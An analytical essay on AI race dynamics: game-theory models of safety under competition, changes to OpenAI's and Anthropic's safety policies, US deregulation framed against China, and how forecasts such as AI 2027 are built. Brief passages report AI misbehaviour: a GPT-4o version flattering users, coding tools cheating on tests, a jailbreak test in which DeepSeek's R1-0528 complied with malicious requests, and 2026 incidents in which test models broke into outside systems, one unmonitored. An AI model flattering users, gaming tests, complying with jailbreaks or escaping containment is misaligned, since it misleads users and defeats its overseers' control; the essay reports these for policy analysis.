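The case for binding rules on frontier AI is stronger if the second claim, that a close rival makes developers careless, is true. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to work out when this should happen. Their models leave out too much to predict what a particular company will do, but they are useful for checking arguments because they show that "a close race is dangerous" is true under some assumptions and false under others.

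### A lead divided by enmity

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a model that many later researchers have extended or disputed. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

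A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but every precaution lowers its score and gives the runner-up an opening. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if

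s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e, but would lose the race if it went further. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

If the gap Δ is 0.2 and enmity e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Suppose a government widens the gap to 0.3, perhaps by restricting the rival's chips, and the rival's anger raises enmity to 0.75. The leader's safety is then 0.3/0.75, which is still 0.4, so the extra hostility has cancelled the whole benefit of the larger gap. Safety would have risen to 0.6 if enmity had stayed at 0.5, and fallen to 0.3 if enmity had risen to 1.

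The formula still partly supports Anthropic's claim that a large lead is safer. One unit of Δ is the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution. If that would save a developer ten months, a Δ of 0.2 is a lead of two months. A leader ten months ahead could be completely safe however hostile its rival was, because the rival could not overtake it even by taking no precautions. (Armstrong and colleagues exclude teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.) So a lead of 12 to 24 months might be enough, depending on how much time precautions take.

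But the leader in this model has no reason to hurry except the rival. It loses nothing by being safer as long as it stays in front, so it uses its whole advantage for safety. A real developer also wants revenue, so it might not use its whole advantage this way.

### More rivals, and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. Each team knows only its own capability in the private-information case, and not even that in the no-information case. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information case, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

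In all three versions, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, capability mostly determines who wins, and a team gains relatively little by taking more risk.

With no information, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so teams choose that safety level, or 1 if the formula gives more. With private information, a team of capability c chooses c/(1 + e(n − 1)), again capped at 1, so less capable teams take more risk.

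The table shows the overall chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, are never more dangerous than teams with more information, a result Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". Teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own when µ is 1, but more dangerous when µ is 5. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all its rivals are weak too, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. When everyone's capability is public, even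 a very capable leader takes risks if a rival is close behind.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is the private-information case with a large µ, where the risk falls from 3 percent to 1 percent because the best of five teams is likely to be capable and therefore careful. This exception is why Ding could cite the model against Anthropic's picture of racing, but it is narrow, and the paper's practical advice is still to encourage groups to merge.

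A newer model supports that advice for companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most of what people can. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold.

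### Luck in research

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Research is rarely so predictable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model and applies it to two countries competing for a dangerous military technology. A country's chance of winning becomes 1/(1 + exp(−m × its advantage in score)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. With an advantage of 0.2, a country wins 73 percent of the time if m is 5 and 88 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the effect of luck shrinks to zero and the model approaches the original.

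Luck makes countries more careful, because cutting safety no longer guarantees victory. In the earlier example, where Δ is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety works out to about 0.89 when m is 5 and 0.53 when m is 10, compared with 0.4 without luck.

The policy in that example looks worse once luck matters. Raising Δ to 0.3 and enmity to 0.75 left the leader's safety unchanged in the original model, but if m is 5, the same change lowers it from 0.89 to about 0.67. An unlucky leader can lose despite a bigger advantage, so the advantage protects it less, while the extra enmity makes both countries more willing to take risks. The case for widening a lead by antagonising the rival therefore depends on the race being decisive.

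Decisiveness also determines whether countries should know about each other's progress. Countries compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44. Public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

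They suggest that races become more decisive as a technology matures, and cite the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States then spent heavily to build one and tested it in 1945, although Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere.

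Their other cases show both effects of information. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, so better information might have prevented some of the build-up. But the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, gave public proof of Soviet progress and made the Americans speed up.

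These cases make the mechanisms easier to believe, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model, so they are a weak test of it. The missile build-up was also partly a competition to have more missiles, which the researchers distinguish from a race to invent something.

### The laggard who gambles

In both models so far, each side chooses its level of safety once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two countries can wait and learn. Each country's knowledge has three levels and has some chance of rising one level in each period. A country can deploy the most powerful version of the technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the third level, the technology is completely safe and reliable. The first country to deploy successfully wins, and a disaster hurts both.

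A close race can be safer than an uneven one if countries are able to wait before deploying their technology. Two countries at the same level each have an even chance of winning if they wait until the technology is safe. A country that is behind will probably lose if it waits, so it may deploy something it barely understands. It does this only if it would hate to lose and its inferior technology has a decent chance of working, and a rival in that position is the most dangerous kind. If either condition fails, it waits, and the race is safer than one between equals.

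"Safer" does not mean safe. Two tied countries that both wait each expect to lose half the time, which costs them e/2 on average. One of them will deploy early if

e × (the chance that deploying settles the race, by victory or disaster) > 2 × (the chance that it causes a disaster).

With enmity of 0.5 and a 50 percent chance of settling the race, a country would accept up to a 12.5 percent risk of disaster on each attempt.

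A policy of widening a lead therefore makes the race safer if it puts the rival completely out of contention, but it could make the race more dangerous than a tie if it leaves a hostile rival with a usable but inferior technology. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to try to manage the gap. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, since in their model it never increases the risk of disaster. A related paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside authority to enforce it.

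*Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes how safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example with enmity of 0.3, neither country uses the most powerful version of the technology as long as each attempt has more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. If researchers get that chance below about 17 percent, both countries deploy it whether they are ahead, behind or tied. An improvement from 21 to 16 percent therefore raises the overall risk of disaster, although further improvements then reduce it. This effect, which economists call risk compensation, is an argument for making large improvements before sharing them, but the paper does not use it to argue against safety research in general.

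There is only limited evidence that real people behave like the frustrated laggard. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a game in which neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. For instance, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often players chose unsafe development. The effect of falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis, and its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis accounted for each player's first move. The finding that players responded to each other was more robust. An unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe move in the next round.

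### Races to superintelligence

Recent models deal with a technology that could kill everyone but would enormously benefit whoever had it first. A small example helps show why they disagree. Suppose superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, no matter who builds it. If it works, the first country to build it gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of coming first. A country's expected payoffs then depend on how much it would lose in a catastrophe.

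| Loss in a catastrophe | Both wait | It races alone | Both race | It waits while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| 300 | 0 | 20 | −20 | −60 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −120 | −160 | −200 |

If the rival will race anyway, racing is better than waiting by 40 in every row. The catastrophe is just as likely either way, so its size does not affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a more sophisticated version of this result and calls it the "cancellation effect". It concludes that a greater danger will not deter countries from racing when the winner takes nearly everything.

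The analysis changes if the rival might wait. The second row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by racing whatever the rival does, yet both end up worse off than if both had waited. In the third row, racing alone is also worse than waiting, so neither country wants to race unless it expects the other to. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" of this kind, because the danger is so great. A trust dilemma has two equilibria (outcomes in which neither side would want to change course on its own): both countries cooperate, or both race.

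*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates how large the loss from superintelligence has to be before a moratorium is in countries' own interest. In the example here, the threshold is a loss of 400. But a model from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development. The disagreement is mostly about which row describes the world, and the mathematics cannot settle that.

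*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the most complete of the recent models, because it lets rivals watch each other and respond. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time, and may become more likely the further the firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms earn profits continuously rather than racing towards a prize. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

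The result depends on the hazard, meaning roughly the rate at which disasters would strike if the firms raced:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Even when they advance side by side, extra growth is worth more to them than the danger costs.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Pacing is an equilibrium.
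- In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half of full speed, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which one firm has a small lead. If that firm slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, it earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. To avoid that loss, it races, which leaves both firms worse off than pacing would have. These values are only illustrative, so the example doesn't show which range the real industry is in.

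Greater danger makes pacing easier in this model, which seems to contradict the cancellation effect. The results differ because a leader that slows down here does reduce the danger for a time, and its rival may then slow down as well.

The leader also treats its lead differently from the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*. When the firms are pacing, the one in front pauses and lets the other catch up to make joint restraint possible. If safety research is too far behind, the leader races on permanently instead, because the wait would be too long and too dangerous. On this account, firms that want to pace need to start before they get far beyond what they know how to make safe.

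Stronger competition for profits does not have the effect that enmity has in the earlier models, either. If the hazard is constant, a larger β lowers the first threshold and leaves the second unchanged. Pacing becomes possible in more cases because firms gain less from advancing together.

Companies use their best AI internally before they release it, so a rival may not notice for some time that a firm has stopped pacing. In the model, if the delay is L, the firm can build a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone reacts. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, unless the hazard can rise above the second threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased models.

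That is nearly the opposite of the curse of too much information, but the models differ. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish cheating, so knowing that a rival would soon find out deters them. Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to companies or countries trying to keep to an agreement. A lead is also useful in that setting, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between two countries. If the follower cheats, it still has to catch up, which gives the leader time to respond.

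Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. That is less certain, because the firms in their model care only about profits, while a government may also fear what a rival would do with the technology.

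## Safety testing and regulation under competition: what companies and governments did

In most of the formal models, a developer may take more risk when a rival is close or likely to race. Since 2023 the leading American developers have weakened some of their safety promises, citing their competitors' behaviour as one reason. The US government has repealed or opposed safety rules, usually citing China. But much of the record does not fit this pattern of weakening safety under competition. Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted the release of very capable models, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training to make it safer.

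### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, argues that competition has already led developers to cut corners. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) compares how long outsiders get to test new models. Around 2023, developers sometimes held a finished model back for many months. By 2025, their system cards, the reports they publish with new models, typically described outside tests lasting a few days to a few weeks. The Decoder mentions reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

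OpenAI gave a technical reason for testing faster. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence". It had built automated tests, and its experts would still examine some questions in depth. Automation explains how OpenAI could test more quickly, but not why it chose to release models so often, which is partly a commercial decision.

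Brundage accepts that better procedures account for some of the change, but argues that if they accounted for all of it, developers would fix a larger share of known or easily discovered problems before release. Yet OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and similar tools cheated on programming problems.

The strongest reply is that a test's length is a poor measure of its quality. An automated test can do in hours what once took a team weeks, and testers who have examined several models know better where to look. Brundage's examples also do not show that developers were missing a larger share of problems than before, because models were doing many more kinds of work by 2025. To settle the question, someone would have to compare, year by year, the number of serious faults that developers found only after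 release with the number they found beforehand. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

Brundage's evidence on security has a similar weakness. RAND researchers found that frontier companies were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state hackers, even though those companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. But RAND also judged the highest level of security "currently not possible", so a company without competitors would not have reached it either, unless it had stopped building stronger models in the meantime.

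In the same volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps defends a fast race, mainly on the grounds that it could reduce the risk of war. She thinks wars start when governments misjudge each other, and that a long period in which nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is would make such mistakes more likely. Faster progress could shorten that period if governments can observe each other's test results and computing power. Even if she is right, a fast race could still produce badly tested systems, and a government or company that fears losing has a reason to hide its test results and computing power.

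### The competitor clause

OpenAI also wrote in its 2025 framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

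The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If people can get instructions for making a pathogen from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal to provide them protects fewer people. But if several companies applied this reasoning to each other in turn, all of them could become less careful than before, even while each stayed slightly more careful than the least careful developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under it.

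Fortune also reported that OpenAI had stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI's stated reason was that it had narrowed the framework to dangers that were severe, measurable and either sudden or irreversible; it did not cite competition. It planned to deal with persuasion through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning.

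### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made the strongest early promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". If a model passed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place before continuing.

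Anthropic first loosened some details of its safety rules. In October 2024 it extended the maximum time between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it decided that its next security level, ASL-3, did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It said that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. The timing looks convenient, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later, but it did not cite a rival as a reason for either change.

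The major change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Hegseth's ultimatum to the company the same day was part of a separate dispute. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

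According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. But the July 2026 version still said that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic had weakened its promise because it expected a problem. This fits the models in which expecting a rival to race is reason enough to race. It is evidence that competition affects safety policies, but not that a competitor had forced Anthropic to release something unsafe.

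Competition was only one of the reasons. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, because stronger models become available before a laboratory trial ends. Some of the planned safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to put in place. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have required expensive safeguards or a pause.

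The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Its first version allowed Anthropic to loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second widened this exception to cover cases where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards by default, with an exception if rivals failed to match them. It now promises more modest ones by default, and stronger ones if rivals do better or it has a clear lead.

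The new policy deals with rivals in an appendix on models that can replace or greatly accelerate large teams of top researchers. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards or delay until it can. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but it makes no firm promise. These cases include a close race in which even one competitor lacks strong safeguards, which would be the most harmful situation if the second claim is right.

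The appendix is also relevant to Anthropic's argument for a large American lead. It commits one company to using a lead for safety, as a sceptic would want. But the lead has to be over every competitor, including OpenAI and Google, so the commitment would not apply if Chinese developers were two years behind and OpenAI only two weeks behind.

In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Williams and Freund came to see the rewrite more favourably because of these additions, and because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worry that other companies will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open. They also argue that a company that blames the lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic's *2028* paper, published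 less than three months after the rewrite, did not include safety rules among its three requests to the US government.

### Rules repealed or opposed in the name of China

According to Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), one of President Trump's first acts in January 2025 was to rescind an order by President Biden that made AI companies report basic safety information. A few days later he told officials to change policies that might hold back AI development. In July, the White House released an action plan to win a "race to achieve global dominance" by removing barriers and red tape.

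Politicians from both parties used the same reasoning. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wanted to outrace China in innovation rather than burden developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind in everything.

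Competition with China was also a main argument for a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A lobbyist for technology companies said that different rules in each state would "only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate still removed the moratorium from a budget bill in July 2025, by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California's law took effect the next month, and New York and Illinois have since prepared to enforce theirs. The argument about China persuaded the administration much more than Congress or the states.

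Pete Hegseth applied the argument to weapons when he ordered the armed forces to bring AI into a range of military systems. He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. Few officials have endorsed racing so openly. Officers can tell from the statement that their superiors would rather they move too fast than too slowly. It does not show which tests, if any, the armed forces then shortened, and military secrecy will make that hard to find out.

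It is harder to know how much China influenced these decisions. The Republican Party's 2024 platform, published months before DeepSeek released R1, had already promised to repeal Biden's order, so that release cannot explain the repeal. The action plan also required officials to delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from federal safety frameworks, which would do little to speed up AI training. Arbel and Tokson suspect that the race sometimes serves as "a convenient alibi" for companies that do not want to prioritise safety. The same could be true of an administration that would have favoured lighter regulation anyway.

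### The safety record of Chinese developers

Supporters of a large American lead often point out that Chinese developers do less about safety. According to Anthropic's paper *2028*, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published safety evaluations. The paper also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. In that test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models.

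In the second case, the testers sent each model plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The result shows that R1-0528's safeguards failed against a well-known technique that the American models mostly resisted. It does not show that R1-0528 would help with almost any crime when simply asked. The Commerce Department has an interest in the comparison because it also promotes American AI abroad, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

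The figures also have other limitations. A company can run tests without publishing them, so the first figure measures openness as well as effort. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, and Chinese developers have since released several generations of models. R1-0528 is also open-weight, and people with some skill can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, Chinese or American. Resistance to jailbreaks matters more for models available only through the developer's own service.

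Chinese developers may also have weak safeguards for reasons unrelated to racing, such as different priorities. A developer that can train a model to follow the Chinese government's line, as DeepSeek did with R1, could probably train it to resist jailbreaks better if the government or customers demanded it. Linking the weak safeguards to competition would require evidence that Chinese developers cut back on testing as they got closer to the leading American models.

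These weak safeguards can still affect American companies. OpenAI's clause refers to any frontier developer, so the release of a dangerous Chinese model could trigger it. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all its competitors are careful, so one Chinese company without strong safeguards would cancel it. So far neither company appears to have cited a particular Chinese model as a reason for lowering its safeguards.

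### The agents that got out

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Meta and Google then confirmed similar incidents with their own models. These incidents are the closest thing so far to a test of the second claim's last step, that less testing leads to actual harm.

No known investigation has blamed the incidents on haste. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic attributed its cases to a misconfiguration that connected the tests to the internet and to the models ignoring signs that they were attacking real systems. Both faults could occur in a company with no competitors. The incidents also happened because developers were testing for dangerous abilities, so they do not show that the companies tested too little.

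OpenAI's case fits the second claim somewhat better. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI now requires a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which increases the computing power they need by about 20 percent. On the same chips, a run that used to take ten weeks would take twelve. A developer in a close race has a clear reason to avoid that delay. But OpenAI may not have expected the model to escape, and no public evidence shows that it considered monitoring and rejected it to save time.

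### Restraint in 2026

In response to the break-in, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for its next model, Astra, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

Astra itself gave OpenAI a second reason for caution. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release, so the company slowed its work on Astra. On 1 September Fortune (2026) reported that Astra would be the first model OpenAI planned to release above this threshold, and that the company would limit the release. OpenAI had written this voluntary rule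 itself, and followed it during a close race.

Anthropic had done something similar in April, less than two months after it dropped its commitment to pause. It gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Although Anthropic no longer wanted to bind itself in advance, it was still willing to give up sales when it thought a particular model was dangerous. Restricting a release also sets a developer back less than stopping development, because it can keep using the model to build the next one.

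Some other evidence from OpenAI points the other way. The Financial Times reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). On 18 August the company announced that it was rewriting the framework that had just slowed Astra down. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the change as part of a tightening of standards, with earlier safeguards and more computing power for understanding how models reason. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face break-in as one reason, and its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, also spoke of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

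On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh had recommended evaluators of this kind. The arrangement also partly addresses Brundage's complaint about how little time outsiders got with each model. How much outside scrutiny it provides will depend on what the groups are able to publish.

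Congress has been slower. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. In an interview reproduced by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu urged Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

### American rivals and Chinese ones

Companies and governments tended to name different rivals. Neither Anthropic's announcement of its February 2026 rewrite, which refers to other AI companies, nor OpenAI's explanation of its competitor clause mentions China. The politicians who wanted fewer rules talked mostly about China. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman discuss commercial and national views of AI separately. They credit commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and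 preventing a concentration of power.

Developers release models so often that the timing of a rival's release is limited evidence of why a company made a decision. When OpenAI published its clause in April 2025, DeepSeek had released R1 three months earlier and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks earlier, and either could have influenced the company. The summer of 2026 provides better evidence. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which reportedly rivalled the best American models, and OpenAI still paused some of its training within weeks. A strong Chinese release was evidently not enough to make the company continue without a pause.

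The length of the leads also suggests that most of the daily pressure comes from other American companies. A two-week pause or a month of outside testing uses up only a small part of a several-month lead over China, but American developers are much closer to each other. Arbel and Tokson observe that the leading companies change places in the rankings almost every month, so OpenAI or Anthropic could lose first place during a month of testing. If most of the pressure does come from American rivals, tighter chip controls would do little to give either company more time.

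National rivalry probably affects companies less directly. The administration opposes regulation, largely in the name of beating China, and companies then cite the lack of regulation as a reason not to commit to more caution than their competitors. Anthropic followed this reasoning in February 2026, when it complained that policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth". According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that by September Altman was saying that safety, not business pressure, had to set OpenAI's pace. An article by Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) was headlined *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

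Arbel and Tokson think developers would balance speed and safety more carefully if policymakers stopped talking about a race with China. In their view, companies would still compete but would take the time to test their systems, if only to avoid being sued. That seems too optimistic about ordinary competition, since Anthropic had other companies in mind when it gave up its pause commitment. Dropping the talk of a race would help mainly if Congress then passed rules that applied to all American developers.

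## AI 2027 and Rhodium's chip scenarios: how forecasts for policy are built

Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause because of a situation that it said had not yet arisen. Governments also act on expectations when they restrict chips, because the effects take years to appear. Two publications show where such expectations come from. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, tells a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people at everything by the end of 2027. *Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026, estimates how two American policies would change the compute gap with China.

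People call all such work forecasting, but it contains three different things:

- A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 50 percent chance that AI can do all of a company's programming by 2030. With enough forecasts from the same person, one can check whether the events they called 50 percent likely happened about half the time.
- A projection calculates what follows from some assumptions. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.25 times a year, it will be about ten times larger in under three years. The arithmetic can be perfect and the result still wrong, if the stock grows more slowly.
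- A scenario is a conditional story. It may have no probability attached, and the main thing to check is whether each event would really lead to the next.

*AI 2027* combines a scenario told as a story, a projection of computing power that supports it, and a separate forecast of when AI can take over programming. Despite the title, most of the forecasters involved gave a median date later than 2027.

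### How the authors built the story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) came from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In 2021 he had written a post forecasting the next five years. Scott Alexander, the blogger who turned *AI 2027* into readable prose, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that the 2021 post could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander is not neutral, but the post is public and specific enough to check.

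For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in computing power, training methods and test scores. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* says "A nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". For 2027, the scenario projects faster progress than those trends imply, because AI speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* warns that this part is much less grounded, and that events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower.

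Romeo Dean, who co-wrote AI 2027, projected its computing power in *Compute Forecast* (2025). The forecast assumes that chips of a given size get 1.35 times faster each year and that factories make 1.65 times as many, so total computing power grows about 2.25 times a year. The leading company also gets a growing share of the total in the forecast, so its computing power grows 3.4 times a year.

Dean labels each part of his forecast by how much evidence he had for it. He calls his figures for chip production and distribution informed forecasts, but calls his account of how the leading company uses its chips "a best guess". In that account, alignment work gets 3 percent of the computing power for internal research in 2027, down from 5 percent in 2024. The company neglects safety as it races because Dean assumed it would, so the scenario is not evidence that racing leads companies to neglect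 safety.

Trend lines cannot show what a president or the Chinese leadership would do, so AI 2027 draws on wargames, in which people play companies and governments and react to each other's moves, and on comments from outside experts. A wargame can produce a response that nobody had thought of. But the players know they are in a game about an AI race and have no voters or shareholders to answer to, so their choices are weak evidence of what officials would do.

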